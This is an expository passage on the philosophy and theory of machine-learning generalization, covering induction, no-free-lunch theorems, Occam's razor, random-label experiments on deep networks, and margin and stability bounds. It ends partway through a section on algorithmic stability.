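Fisher's reasoning breaks down when the data show that something exceptional has happened. If 50,000 photographs of ten equally common kinds all showed ships, nobody should rely on the bound, even though such samples almost never occur. Neyman's reasoning covers all of a person's uses of the method taken together, but not a subset selected from them. A company might train a thousand predictors, 50 of which violate the bound, and release the hundred with the lowest training errors. All 50 could be among that hundred, because the bound fails precisely when a training error is misleadingly low.

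A practical remedy is to make δ very small, which loosens the bounds only slightly because they depend on its logarithm. For a thousand predictors and 50,000 photographs, going from one failure in twenty to one in a million raises the margin only from 1.0 to 1.4 percentage points. A small δ also helps a Bayesian. If a bound fails with probability at most δ under every distribution, it also fails with probability at most δ on average over any prior on those distributions. So the samples that leave a posterior probability of failure of √δ or more have a total probability of at most √δ. With δ at one in a million, both figures are one in a thousand. With δ at one in four, both are one half, and the two-observation example reaches this limit because half of all samples leave an even chance of error.

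A guarantee with a tiny failure probability δ supports a conclusion about the particular predictor that was learned, provided that the assumptions hold and the sample shows no sign of being exceptional. A separate test set gives a tighter margin of error, but using one still means drawing a conclusion about a single case from the reliability of a procedure across many samples.

### Popper, Hume and the problem of induction

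Some authors have made the stronger claim that the theory answers an old question in philosophy. In the eighteenth century David Hume asked what justifies reasoning from past cases to future ones. Logic alone can't justify it, because the future could differ from the past without contradiction. Experience can't either, because citing the past success of such reasoning assumes what it is meant to prove.

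Karl Popper responded by giving up on induction and saying that science proceeds by refutation. He held that a good theory rules something out, so that observations could prove it wrong. Vapnik connected this idea to his own theory. A class has finite VC dimension exactly when it rules out some labelling of every large enough set of points. This affects how much evidence a good fit provides. If coin tosses had decided the labels of 100 points on a line, the chance that some interval fits them perfectly would be about 4 in 10²⁷. A class that shatters the 100 points would fit them perfectly whatever their labels, so its fit is no evidence of a pattern in the labels.

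Popper believed that theories with fewer free parameters are more falsifiable. The sine waves have a single parameter but infinite VC dimension, so having few parameters does not guarantee falsifiability. Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor: The Core Argument*, reports that Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik, and the philosopher Gilbert Harman with Sanjeev Kulkarni, consider the VC dimension the better measure of falsifiability. Unlike Popper, who denied that a theory's past success is any reason to expect future success, learning theorists expect a successful predictor from a small class to keep succeeding, and they quantify that expectation.

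Harman and Kulkarni's book *Reliable Reasoning* (2007) treats the problem of induction as largely a question about which inductive methods are reliable, and uses learning theory to answer it. But "reliable" can mean several things. For methods that search through ever larger classes, the book relies on universal consistency, the property that the risk approaches the best achievable value as the data grow without limit. Sterkenburg's 2026 paper notes that this property is weak. When the possible inputs are countable, even a program that memorizes its examples and answers 0 everywhere else has it. Bounds for a given sample size are a better basis for calling a method reliable.

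Those bounds still don't answer Hume, for two reasons. First, they assume that the data are i.i.d., so new cases come from the same distribution as old ones. This is a statistical version of Hume's uniformity of nature. Mathematicians can prove that learning works wherever the assumption is true, but that proof can't establish that the assumption is true of our world, and in practice it often isn't. Second, the theory requires a hypothesis class but doesn't supply one. Even in a perfectly uniform world, whether the guarantee is useful depends on which class is chosen.

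### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, show how much depends on that choice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate them with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds, and these features determine whether a bowl is tasty. Somebody has tried six kinds and found them all bad. One learning rule predicts that the other two are also bad, and another predicts that both are tasty.

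| Truth about the two untried kinds | Mistakes of the pessimistic rule | Mistakes of the contrary rule |
|---|---|---|
| bad, bad | 0 | 2 |
| bad, tasty | 1 | 1 |
| tasty, bad | 1 | 1 |
| tasty, tasty | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Any other pair of guesses also averages one mistake in two, no better than tossing a coin. The same count gives this average for any number of features and any incomplete sample. Wolpert concluded that, at least on average and as far as formal proof can establish, "all learning algorithms are equivalent".

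Soon after the theorems appeared, critics noticed that their weak point is the average. Giving the four rows equal weight is the same as deciding by a coin toss whether each untried kind is tasty. Even after a thousand bad kinds of oatmeal, the next would still have an even chance of being tasty, so nobody could learn anything by any method. Wolpert replied that people who reject equal weights must show that the true weights favour their own algorithm. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that equal weights are also an assumption, for which Wolpert gives no good reason. They also see no reason to suppose that possible learning problems have objective probabilities at all.

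Without the averaging, the proof of the learnability theorem still shows the weaker result that every rule fails in some situation where another succeeds. The pessimistic rule, for example, fails if both untried kinds are tasty. Every rule for making predictions from data therefore has an *inductive bias*, meaning that it prefers some predictors to others that fit the data equally well, and it succeeds only where this preference suits the problem.

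### Guarantees relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this result but deny that it leaves learning methods unjustified. The theorems are about rules that take only data as input. Empirical risk minimization also needs a hypothesis class, which the user supplies and which is the source of most of the bias. The method should therefore be judged by whether it does well with the class it is given.

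Learning theory gives a reason to prefer empirical risk minimization to its opposite, a method that picks the predictor with the highest training error. For a finite class F and n training examples, the average risk of the predictor that empirical risk minimization returns exceeds the lowest risk in the class by at most √(ln|F| / 2n). With a thousand predictors and 50,000 photographs, that is 0.8 percentage points. By the same mathematics, the average risk of the opposite method is within 0.8 points of the highest in the class. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call it "an aberration" to say that these two methods are equally justified. They make the same case for choosing among learning methods by their error on held-out data.

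This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems. If a coin toss had decided which of two labels each possible photograph received, all thousand predictors would almost certainly have a risk near 50 per cent. The guarantee would still hold, so empirical risk minimization would return a predictor nearly as good as the best of them, but even the best would be little better than guessing.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept the objection that trusting the training error at all is a bias, since it presumes that the evidence so far is not misleading. But they say this bias comes from the i.i.d. assumption, which is part of the statement of the problem and provably favours low training error over high.

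Sterkenburg and Grünwald also borrow an argument from the philosopher Elliott Sober against Hume's way of posing the question. Every inductive inference needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that there is one assumption, such as the uniformity of nature, that all of them need. An engineer who sorts photographs, for example, only needs beliefs about photographs. This makes the demand for justification more manageable but doesn't meet it, because the engineer's beliefs rest on earlier inferences, which had assumptions of their own. They concede that the full justification of a learned predictor leads back to Hume's original problem. Their argument does defeat the claim that all learning methods are equally good, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular hypothesis class is the right one.

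### From learning theory to Occam's razor

Traditional advice about choosing a class is to keep it simple. In 1987 Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth published a theorem that they offered as a justification for Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. There are fewer than 2¹⁰¹ strings of at most 100 bits, so any given binary language can describe fewer than 2¹⁰¹ rules that briefly. By the finite-class bound, with 50,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence, every one of these rules has a risk at most 2.7 percentage points above its training error. A short rule that fits the training data well will therefore probably do well on new data.

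Herrmann, in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020), objects that this has nothing to do with being short. The same bound holds for any 2¹⁰¹ rules, even if each takes a million bits to describe, because it depends only on the number of rules. Herrmann proves a theorem, closely parallel to the original, that on the same reading would justify an "Anti-Occam's Razor", a preference for complex rules. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that Herrmann leaves out parts of the definition of an Occam algorithm that rule out an opposite version. They also say that such algorithms were a pragmatic basis for practical methods rather than a failed attempt to justify the razor. A notebook entry, *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, is sympathetic to much of this reply but considers Herrmann's algorithms well defined. It adds that both Herrmann's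 algorithms and the original ones depend on the language used to describe the rules.

That dependence is a serious problem for the 1987 argument, since a language can give any single rule a short name. Sterkenburg's 2024 paper avoids it by attaching simplicity to the class. The argument has the form of means and ends:

1. Somebody has a classification problem that fits the framework, with i.i.d. data and a loss that counts mistakes.
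2. This person already knows something about the problem and wants a method that does well relative to that knowledge.
3. Doing well means learning, in the PAC sense, the class that expresses this knowledge.
4. By the learnability theorem, a method can do this only if the VC dimension of the class is finite, and a lower dimension gives a stronger guarantee.
5. A class of low VC dimension is simple, in the sense that it can fit few patterns.

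One should therefore express one's knowledge as a simple class, as far as one can. Herrmann's construction is not a counterexample, because a small set of rules is a simple class even if the rules are very long. But this conclusion is weaker than Occam's razor as most people understand it, because it gives no reason to prefer the simpler of two rules in the same class that fit equally well.

The qualification "as far as one can" matters a great deal, because a class with only one predictor has VC dimension 0 and the best guarantee, but leaves nothing to learn. Prior knowledge is what keeps one from shrinking the class that far, and the theory does not address it. In 1999 the computer scientist Pedro Domingos similarly complained that the results offer no guidance on how to choose the class, and Sterkenburg accepts this. The third premise is also open to challenge. Someone who can rule out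 bizarre distributions does not need a guarantee that covers them, and without that requirement a finite VC dimension is no longer necessary.

### Trading fit for simplicity

Often people know too little to commit themselves to a simple class. Sterkenburg's 2026 paper extends the argument to this case, using *structural risk minimization*, a method of Vapnik and Chervonenkis. Before seeing the data, the user arranges a rich class as a sequence of simpler ones, H₁, H₂ and so on, such as boundaries described by polynomials of degree 1, 2 and upwards. Each class H_k gets a weight w_k, and the weights add up to at most 1. The method then picks the predictor with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty of the order of

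√( (d_k + ln(1/w_k) + ln(1/δ)) / n ),

where d_k is the VC dimension of the first class in the sequence that contains the predictor. Adding a penalty for complexity to the training error is a form of *regularization*. The argument for it runs as follows:

1. The class that someone is willing to assume is too rich for a useful guarantee, or for any. The class of all polynomial boundaries, for example, has infinite VC dimension.
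2. A weaker guarantee is available if the user divides the class into a sequence of simple ones and penalizes the later ones. The error term then depends on where in the sequence the best predictor lies, which the user doesn't know in advance.
3. There is much to gain and little to lose. If a good predictor lies early in the sequence, the guarantee is far stronger than without the division, and if not, it is only slightly weaker.
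4. The user can usually find out which of these has happened. A low training error from an early class is a reason to trust the predictor. A high training error, or a choice from far along the sequence, is a reason to start again with a different design.

It follows that regularization is a sensible policy even for somebody who does not believe that the truth is simple.

The third premise is easy to check using a hundred nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100, equal weights and 95 per cent confidence. The penalty for a predictor in the 25th class is 44 per cent lower than the corresponding term for the undivided class, while the penalty for a predictor that appears only in the 100th is 2 per cent higher.

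One objection is that the argument is circular. The user decides which predictors come early, so the method does well if the truth lies there and badly otherwise. John Norton, a philosopher of science, holds that appeals to simplicity always stand in for such facts about the subject. Sterkenburg answers that a policy can be clever without being a claim about the world, and the figures of 44 and 2 per cent support this. But they support only having some penalty, not any particular one, since a user could put a small set of very odd functions first and get equally strong guarantees for them.

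The order must also be fixed before the data arrive. Otherwise, anyone could find a highly irregular function that fits the sample perfectly and make it the only member of the first class. The penalty would then be tiny, but the guarantee would not hold, for the same reason that a lookup table's perfect training score is worthless. The fourth premise has a similar weakness because it relies on drawing conclusions from a training error that has already been observed, which again requires Fisher's or Neyman's extra step. Sterkenburg acknowledges this and calls the reasoning about late classes somewhat informal.

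### Deep networks

Neither argument describes how people build deep networks. Sterkenburg writes in the 2024 paper that practitioners mostly try out general designs whose biases nobody understands well, and justify the result by its performance on test data. The advice to keep the class simple hardly applies to classes as rich as those of deep networks. The advice to regularize is closer to practice, but the 2026 paper does not claim that its argument covers deep-learning techniques such as stopping training early. It also concedes that both pieces of advice may be outdated, since very complex classes can predict well without regularization. Sterkenburg still thinks that the theory's core components may well remain essential to whatever comes next.

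A more basic difficulty than loose bounds is that a guarantee relative to a model requires a clear distinction between the model, which the user chooses, and the method, which works with any model. Sterkenburg (2023), in the lecture slides *Epistemology and theory of machine learning*, observes that deep learning seems to lose this distinction, because stochastic gradient descent appears to have a bias of its own. If the model is everything the network can compute, the classical guarantees are vacuous. Sterkenburg raises the possibility that training reaches only a much smaller set of functions, in which case the classical account would still apply. To get a classical guarantee this way, someone would have to specify the smaller set without looking at the training labels.

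## The random-label experiments and what they refute

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang and colleagues (2016) tested whether stochastic gradient descent reaches only a small, simple part of what a network can compute. They trained ordinary networks on randomly labelled photographs. One photograph of a dog might be labelled "aeroplane" and the next "ship", so there was no pattern linking images to labels. A method confined to simple predictors could not have fitted these labels, and its training error would have stayed high, but the networks fitted them almost perfectly.

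### Real labels, random labels and noise

On CIFAR-10 the researchers used small versions of two well-known image networks, Inception and AlexNet, which apply the same small filters all over a picture. They also used two multilayer perceptrons, plain networks that connect every unit to all the units of the next layer. Each network trained on the true labels and then, with the same settings, on random ones. These are the results without regularization, in per cent:

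| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 100 | 85.75 | 100 | 9.78 |
| Inception without batch normalization | 1,649,402 | 100 | 82.00 | 100 | 10.12 |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100 | 52.39 | 100 | 10.48 |
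| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

The networks trained on random labels classified only 10 per cent of new photographs correctly, which is no better than guessing among the ten kinds of photograph.

In other runs the researchers replaced only some of the labels with random ones. The networks still reached zero training error at every level of corruption, but their test error rose steadily towards 90 per cent as the proportion of random labels increased. The networks evidently learned whatever pattern the remaining true labels contained and memorized the random ones.

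The networks also reached zero training error when the researchers shuffled the pixels of all photographs in the same way, shuffled each photograph differently, or replaced the photographs with random noise. The networks began to fit pure noise sooner than real photographs with random labels, perhaps because noise images differ more from one another than photographs of cats do.

ImageNet is a much larger collection, with 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes. A full-sized Inception network learned 95.20 per cent of its random labels and classified 0.11 per cent of the test photographs correctly, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. Zhang and colleagues had not adjusted any settings for the random labels, and thought that doing so might have raised the training accuracy to 100 per cent.

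### Switching regularization off

Another possible explanation is that regularization keeps the networks simple. The researchers examined the two usual precautions, *data augmentation* (altered copies of the photographs) and *weight decay* (the penalty on large parameters), as well as *dropout*, which disables randomly chosen units at each training step. On CIFAR-10, going without augmentation and weight decay lowered test accuracy by only about three points for Inception and five for AlexNet. On ImageNet the difference was larger:

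| Labels | Regularization | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | augmentation, dropout, weight decay | 92.18 | 77.84 |
| True | augmentation | 92.33 | 72.95 |
| True | weight decay | 90.60 | 67.18 |
| True | none | 99.53 | 59.80 |
| Random | dropout, weight decay | 91.18 | 0.09 |
| Random | weight decay | 87.81 | 0.12 |
| Random | none | 95.20 | 0.11 |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularization is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for controlling the gap. The figures support "not sufficient" well, since a network with dropout and weight decay still learned 91 per cent of the random labels. Whether "not necessary" holds depends on whether the standard is accuracy or the size of the gap. The unregularized network predicts well, since its accuracy of 59.80 per cent is about 600 times better than guessing. But its gap is large, at about 40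 percentage points, compared with 14 for the network with all three forms of regularization.

### How few weights are enough

The experiments cover only particular networks and labels, but a short theorem in the same paper covers all labels. For any n distinct inputs of d numbers each, a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can produce any set of outputs. The proof constructs the network directly.

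1. Choose a direction a, which takes d weights, such that the inputs have different positions x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ along it.
2. Choose n thresholds that alternate with these positions, b₁ < x₁ < b₂ < x₂ < … < bₙ < xₙ. Hidden unit j outputs the distance by which an input's position exceeds bⱼ, or zero if it does not.
3. Choose the n output weights one at a time. Only the first unit is active at x₁, so its weight can be set to give the desired output there. At x₂ the second unit is active as well, and its weight can correct whatever the first unit produces. Each later unit corrects the output at its own position without disturbing the earlier ones.

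For CIFAR-10, where the researchers cropped the photographs to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, the theorem's network needs 102,352 weights. The small Inception network has 16 times as many parameters. However, the theorem covers only what some network can represent, not what gradient descent finds. The hidden layer would need 50,000 units, and nobody trains a network of this form. The experiments are stronger evidence because they use standard designs and training.

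### The argument against class-level measures

The argument that Zhang and colleagues draw from these results has three premises:

1. The same hypothesis class and the same training algorithm fit both true labels and random labels.
2. A quantity that has the same value in both cases cannot explain why the network predicts well in only one of them.
3. VC dimension, Rademacher complexity and uniform stability are such quantities.

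Therefore, none of the three explains why deep networks predict well. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021), an updated version of the paper, states the second premise explicitly as a test.

On random labels, Inception's gap was about 90 percentage points. A bound that takes no account of the labels gives the same limit on the gap for random labels as for true ones. So unless the random sample was one of the rare exceptions that such bounds allow, the limit must also be at least 90 points for the true labels, where the measured gap was 14. The finite-class bound for this network was about 19, or 1,900 percentage points. Less crude counting might lower that figure, but no refinement of the same kind of bound could bring it below 90 points.

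The VC dimension belongs on the list because it depends only on the class. Rademacher complexity uses the training photographs but not their labels, since random signs take the labels' place, and the experiment comes close to measuring it directly. A class that fits random labels perfectly matches random signs as well as any class can. (CIFAR-10 has ten labels rather than two, but the researchers expect the same result for related problems with two.)

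The uniform stability of a training algorithm is the largest change in loss that replacing one training example can cause, over all possible samples. The average gap between training and test error cannot exceed it. The possible samples include ones with random labels, so if the gap there is 90 points, uniform stability must be at least about 0.9 for true labels too. Hardt and Recht had themselves published a stability bound for stochastic gradient descent, with Yoram Singer, but the 2016 paper acknowledges that this analysis allowed only a few passes over the data, far fewer than the networks needed.

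Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain why replacing the full class with the predictors that training can reach does not help. If that smaller set were simple, all its members would have small gaps between training and test error. A network with 90 per cent test error on random labels would then also have a high training error, but its training error was zero. The experiment leaves open whether a still smaller set, containing only the predictors that training reaches from true labels, is simple. Describing that set requires knowledge of how real labels relate to photographs, which class-level measures leave out.

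### How far the premises hold

In the paper's own experiments, AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit random labels, which is an exception to the claim that the same algorithm fits both true and random labels. This weakens the claim only slightly, because AlexNet without weight decay did fit random labels, and removing weight decay lowered its test accuracy on true labels by only about one percentage point.

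The claim about explanation is true only of a quantity that is supposed to explain generalization by itself, as a small VC dimension would. Something can be the same in two cases and still be part of the explanation, as oxygen is part of the explanation of a fire even though the unburnt house next door had oxygen too. The design of the network is an example. Inception and the three-layer perceptron have similar numbers of parameters and both fit random labels, yet on new photographs with true labels Inception is right 86 per cent of the time and the perceptron 52 per cent. Design clearly matters, in combination with the kind of data.

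Comparing the networks with one another, rather than true labels with random ones, reveals a second problem for the classical measures. All the networks in the first table fit random labels almost perfectly, so their Rademacher complexities are all near the maximum. Yet their generalization gaps on true labels range from 14 to nearly 50 points, so Rademacher complexity fails to distinguish good designs from bad ones.

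### What the experiments leave standing

The theorems of statistical learning theory remain true. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the theorems are conditional, and that deep networks do not meet the condition. In 2016 Zhang and colleagues wrote that their observations "rule out all of VC-dimension, Rademacher complexity, and uniform stability" as explanations of generalization. The 2021 version has the milder phrase "several standard generalization bounds".

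Quantities that depend on the labels or on the trained network, such as margins, can differ between true and random labels, so the argument does not apply to them. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite a remark by the theorist Mikhail Belkin that the random-label results do not yet rule out margin bounds.

Other researchers soon found that networks with the same design and the same perfect training score can differ in ways that are measurable without a test set. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) counted "critical samples", which are inputs close to a point where the network changes its answer. Networks trained on noise had many more of them than networks trained on real data, which suggests a more complicated decision boundary. Networks trained on a mixture of the two learned the general patterns first, and their share of critical samples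 rose sharply as they later fitted the noise.

But a measure that distinguishes true labels from random ones may still fail to show which of two predictors generalizes better. Zhang and colleagues found that the weight vector of a linear predictor had a much larger norm when they forced the predictor to fit random labels on additional data. Yet on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a preprocessing step reduced the test error from 1.2 to 0.6 per cent while the norm rose from about 220 to 390, so choosing the predictor with the smaller norm would have meant choosing the worse one.

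### Gaussian processes do the same

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, objects that none of this is peculiar to deep networks. The evidence includes a replication of the CIFAR-10 experiment that Wilson and Izmailov (2020) first ran in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*. They used a *Gaussian process*, a Bayesian method that starts from a prior over functions. Under their prior, similar photographs tend to get similar outputs. They trained ten models, each to separate one kind of photograph from the other nine, and assigned each photograph to the class whose model was most confident. They repeated this with increasing shares of random labels. The Gaussian process fitted the altered training labels without error, and its accuracy on new photographs was reasonable and fell steadily as the share grew, much as it had for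 the networks.

The replication extends the argument by showing that class-level measures fail for Gaussian processes too, and it contradicts none of the three premises. It does refute the idea that only deep networks can both fit noise and predict well. Wilson attributes that idea to Zhang and colleagues, which is not quite fair. Their paper's section on linear models reports that a simple kernel method with no regularization fitted CIFAR-10 exactly and had a test error of 46 per cent, compared with 90 for guessing. They wrote that the success of linear models is not necessarily easy to understand either.

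Wilson's more serious objection is to the argument by Zhang and colleagues in 2016 that researchers had "yet to discover a precise formal measure under which these enormous models are simple". Wilson answers that such measures had existed for decades, in PAC-Bayes bounds and in bounds based on how far one can compress a trained network. These measures take different values for true and random labels. Wilson and Izmailov found related evidence when they estimated the *marginal likelihood*, the probability that a model's prior gives to the training labels. It fell as they altered more labels, both for a Gaussian process on two of the ten kinds of photograph and for a deep network. Wilson agrees that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity fail the test.

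### Features learned without labels

A different reply concerns the claim that networks fit random labels at all. Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020), in *For self-supervised learning, Rationality implies generalization, provably*, studied classifiers trained in two stages. In the first, a deep network learns from the photographs alone, for example by recognizing that two altered copies come from the same original. This *self-supervised* learning produces a list of features for each photograph. In the second stage, the features stay fixed, and a simple classifier, usually linear, learns to predict the labels from them.

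These methods cannot memorize random labels. With the self-supervised method SimCLR, training accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94 per cent for true labels but only 22 per cent for random ones. With another, AMDIM, it fell from 94 to 18 per cent. SimCLR still predicted well, with a test accuracy of 92 per cent on true labels. In a blog post on the work, *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?*, Bansal, Kaplun and Barak add that training and test accuracy decline together as the share of random labels grows, whereas with ordinary methods training accuracy stays at 100 per cent while test accuracy collapses.

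Their bound comes from a second training run in which they replace a small share η of the labels, usually 5 per cent, with random ones. They always count accuracy against the original labels, and they split the gap into three parts:

- The *robustness gap* is the training accuracy lost because of the noise.
- The *memorization gap* is the accuracy on all training photographs in the noisy run minus the accuracy on the mislabelled ones. A network that memorizes every label gets all the mislabelled photographs wrong, so its memorization gap is close to 100 points.
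- The *rationality gap* is the accuracy on mislabelled training photographs minus the accuracy on new photographs. It is positive only if a wrong label is more helpful than no label.

Counting any negative part as zero, the three add up to at least the generalization gap. This holds for every training method. The theorem specific to two-stage methods is that the memorization gap is at most

(1/η) √(C / 2n),

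where C measures the complexity of the second stage only. However large the network that produced the features, it does not enter the formula. C is never more than the number of bits needed to describe the simple classifier, but with 50,000 photographs and 5 per cent noise, the bound becomes vacuous once C exceeds a few hundred bits, and a linear classifier with thousands of weights takes far more than that to write down. So Bansal and colleagues used a smaller version of C, which measures how much the classifier's mistakes reveal about the altered labels. They estimated it for CIFAR-10 from 20 runs with fresh noise. Some of the results, in percentage points except for the last column:

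| Method | Data | Altered copies in second stage | Measured gap | Bound | Test accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | yes | −7.4 | 3.5 | 67 |
| SimCLR, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | yes | −2.9 | 6.6 | 92 |
| SimCLR, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | no | 2.0 | 15.8 | 92 |
| AMDIM, its own network | CIFAR-10 | no | 6.7 | 70.5 | 87 |
| AMDIM, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | no | 14.7 | 100 | 66 |
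| SimCLR v2, ResNet-101 | ImageNet | yes | 0.6 | 47.9 | 77 |

(A gap can be negative because altered copies are harder to classify than the original photographs.) A bound of 16 points on a classifier that is right 92 per cent of the time is far tighter than any bound based on the VC dimension. But it assumes a small rationality gap, so it is not a guarantee in the classical sense. Checking that assumption for a given classifier requires measuring its accuracy on new photographs, which already gives an estimate of the risk. Bansal and colleagues state the assumption openly and support it with measurements, in which the rationality gap was mostly close to zero on CIFAR-10 and at most about 5.5 points on ImageNet. They also prove that one could turn a method with a large rationality gap into a more accurate one, though only by retraining it for every new photograph.

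They give an example to show why they need the assumption. Suppose the first stage produces excellent features for every training photograph and a list of zeros for any other. It can do this without labels by memorizing the training photographs. The second stage then fits true labels well and random labels badly, just as it would if the features also worked on new photographs, but on new photographs the classifier does no better than chance. So a method that cannot fit random labels can still have an enormous gap between its accuracy on training photographs and on new ones, and a low Rademacher complexity in the second stage does not explain why SimCLR predicts well.

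The self-supervised results therefore limit the argument of Zhang and colleagues, but they do not vindicate the classical measures. The same algorithm fits both true and random labels when the network learns everything from the labels, but not when a two-stage method keeps the features fixed. Bansal and colleagues did not study the common practice of adjusting the whole network in the second stage.

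### The verdict ten years later

On 25 April 2026, LawrenceC published a retrospective on the online forum LessWrong called *The paper that killed deep learning theory*. The title refers to the attempt to extend statistical learning theory to networks trained with stochastic gradient descent by finding a sense in which they are simple and deriving realistic bounds from it. LawrenceC recalls cautious optimism about this attempt in early 2016 and says the random-label paper shattered that optimism, but admits that "killed" is a bit of an exaggeration.

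A reader asked what results would have supported theories like VC dimension. LawrenceC replied that networks might have been unable to fit random labels, or might have needed, say, 100 times as many training steps. According to the post, they needed only 1.5 to 3.5 times as many. The experiment could therefore have supported the classical account.

Another reader objected that a standard textbook from 2014 already covered structural risk minimization and PAC-Bayes bounds, neither of which requires the whole hypothesis class to be simple. The reader argued that a theorist in 2016 should have concluded that gradient descent implicitly penalizes complexity, and looked for the right way to measure it. Many theorists did look for such a measure. The 2021 version of the paper lists later attempts at tighter bounds and studies of implicit regularization, so research continued, largely in a new direction.

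Within days LawrenceC published a partial retraction, *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. In it, LawrenceC is less pessimistic about a different line of work, the mathematics of extremely wide networks, which has given engineers a way to apply training settings from small networks to large ones. But LawrenceC still considers the random-label paper, along with a 2019 paper by Nagarajan and Kolter, "genuinely damning for the older PAC-Bayes / uniform-convergence approaches".

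The random-label experiments justify that verdict for uniform convergence over everything a network can learn to fit. They don't justify it for PAC-Bayes, at least on their own, because the complexity term in PAC-Bayes bounds depends on the outcome of training. Wilson cites Dziugaite and Roy, who in 2017 computed such bounds for networks trained on handwritten digits. The bound was informative for true labels and vacuous for random ones.

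## Bounds that depend on the trained network or the training procedure

One way to avoid the random-label argument is to measure the size of the trained weights, which may be larger when the labels are random. Another is to prove a limit on how much the training algorithm's result can depend on any single example.

### A margin bound for deep networks

For a linear classifier, the margin bound needs only the length of the weight vector, the length of the inputs and the margin. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, extended it to networks with any number of layers. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, every network and every margin γ > 0 satisfy

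risk ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + C [ ‖X‖ R ln W / (γn) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) ],

where C covers constants and logarithmic factors. R is the *spectral complexity* of the network. For L layers it is

R = (ρ₁s₁)(ρ₂s₂)…(ρ_L s_L) × [ (b₁/s₁)^(2/3) + … + (b_L/s_L)^(2/3) ]^(3/2).

- The margin of an example is the score of its correct label minus the highest score of any other label.
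- ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of all the inputs. If every input has length D, then ‖X‖/n equals D/√n, so the bound has the usual square root of n.
- s_i is the *spectral norm* of layer i, the largest factor by which its table of weights can lengthen a list of numbers. ρ_i is the corresponding factor for the fixed function that follows, and equals 1 for ReLU. The product of all these factors limits how much the scores can change when the input moves by a distance of 1.
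- b_i measures how far the layer's weights are from a reference table chosen before training. It takes the distance for each unit's incoming weights and adds up these distances over the units. For many networks the reference table is simply all zeros.
- W is the size of the widest layer, and it matters only through its logarithm.

The formula does not contain the number of parameters. For a single layer with one output and a zero reference table, R equals B, the length of the weight vector, and the formula reduces to the linear-classifier bound BD/(γ√n), up to logarithmic factors.

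Dividing by γ is necessary because the scale of the scores is arbitrary. Doubling all the weights in the last layer doubles every score, every margin and (with zero reference tables) R, but changes no predicted label, so R and γ are informative only as a ratio.

The bound's weakness is that the product can grow exponentially with depth. If every layer can lengthen its input up to threefold, the product is 243 for five layers and 59,049 for ten. These figures are a worst case, because the input that one layer stretches most may not produce the list that the next layer stretches most.

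The proof approximates the infinitely many possible weight matrices in each layer with a finite list, chosen so that every matrix is close to one on the list. Each later layer i multiplies the approximation error by at most ρ_i s_i, which is why the bound contains a product of these factors. Counting the combinations of listed matrices across layers then gives a bound on the Rademacher complexity. The theorem is therefore still a uniform-convergence result, even though the bound's value differs from one network to the next. Bartlett and colleagues also proved that the Rademacher complexity of ReLU networks whose spectral norms multiply to at most r grows in proportion to r, so any bound on the complexity of that class must grow with r too.

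In their experiments they examined margins instead of computing a numerical guarantee. They trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 without regularization, once with true labels and once with random ones. The raw margins looked similar, but after division by R and the size of the inputs, the margins for random labels were clearly smaller. MNIST digits, which are easy to classify, had much larger normalized margins than CIFAR-10. The weights kept growing throughout training, but the normalized margins and the generalization gap leveled off. So this measure distinguishes training on true labels from training on random ones, which the VC dimension does not. The theorem does not explain why stochastic gradient descent should find networks with large normalized margins, and the paper lists this as an open problem.

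### Stability of the training algorithm

The uniform stability of a training algorithm, here called ε, is the largest change in loss that replacing one training example can cause. If the algorithm makes random choices, such as the order of the examples, the loss is an average over those choices. The lookup table from the first section is very unstable because replacing one stored photograph raises the expected loss on that photograph from 0 to 0.9.

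Stability limits the average gap for a simple reason:

1. Train on a sample S and measure the loss on a fresh example z′. On average, this is the risk.
2. Put z′ into the sample in place of one of the old examples, train again, and measure the loss on z′. Now z′ is a training example like any other, so on average this is the training error.
3. The two predictors come from samples that differ in one example, and both steps measure the loss on the same z′. The two averages therefore differ by at most ε.

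This argument does not use a hypothesis class. However, it bounds only the average gap over samples, whereas the earlier bounds hold with probability 1 − δ.

Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, applied the idea to stochastic gradient descent. They compare two training runs that start from the same weights and use the same order of examples, on samples that differ in one place. Two conditions limit how far the runs can drift apart. The loss may change by at most L when the parameters move by a distance of 1, and its slope may change by at most β. (Counting mistakes violates both conditions, so the theorem concerns a smooth substitute loss.)

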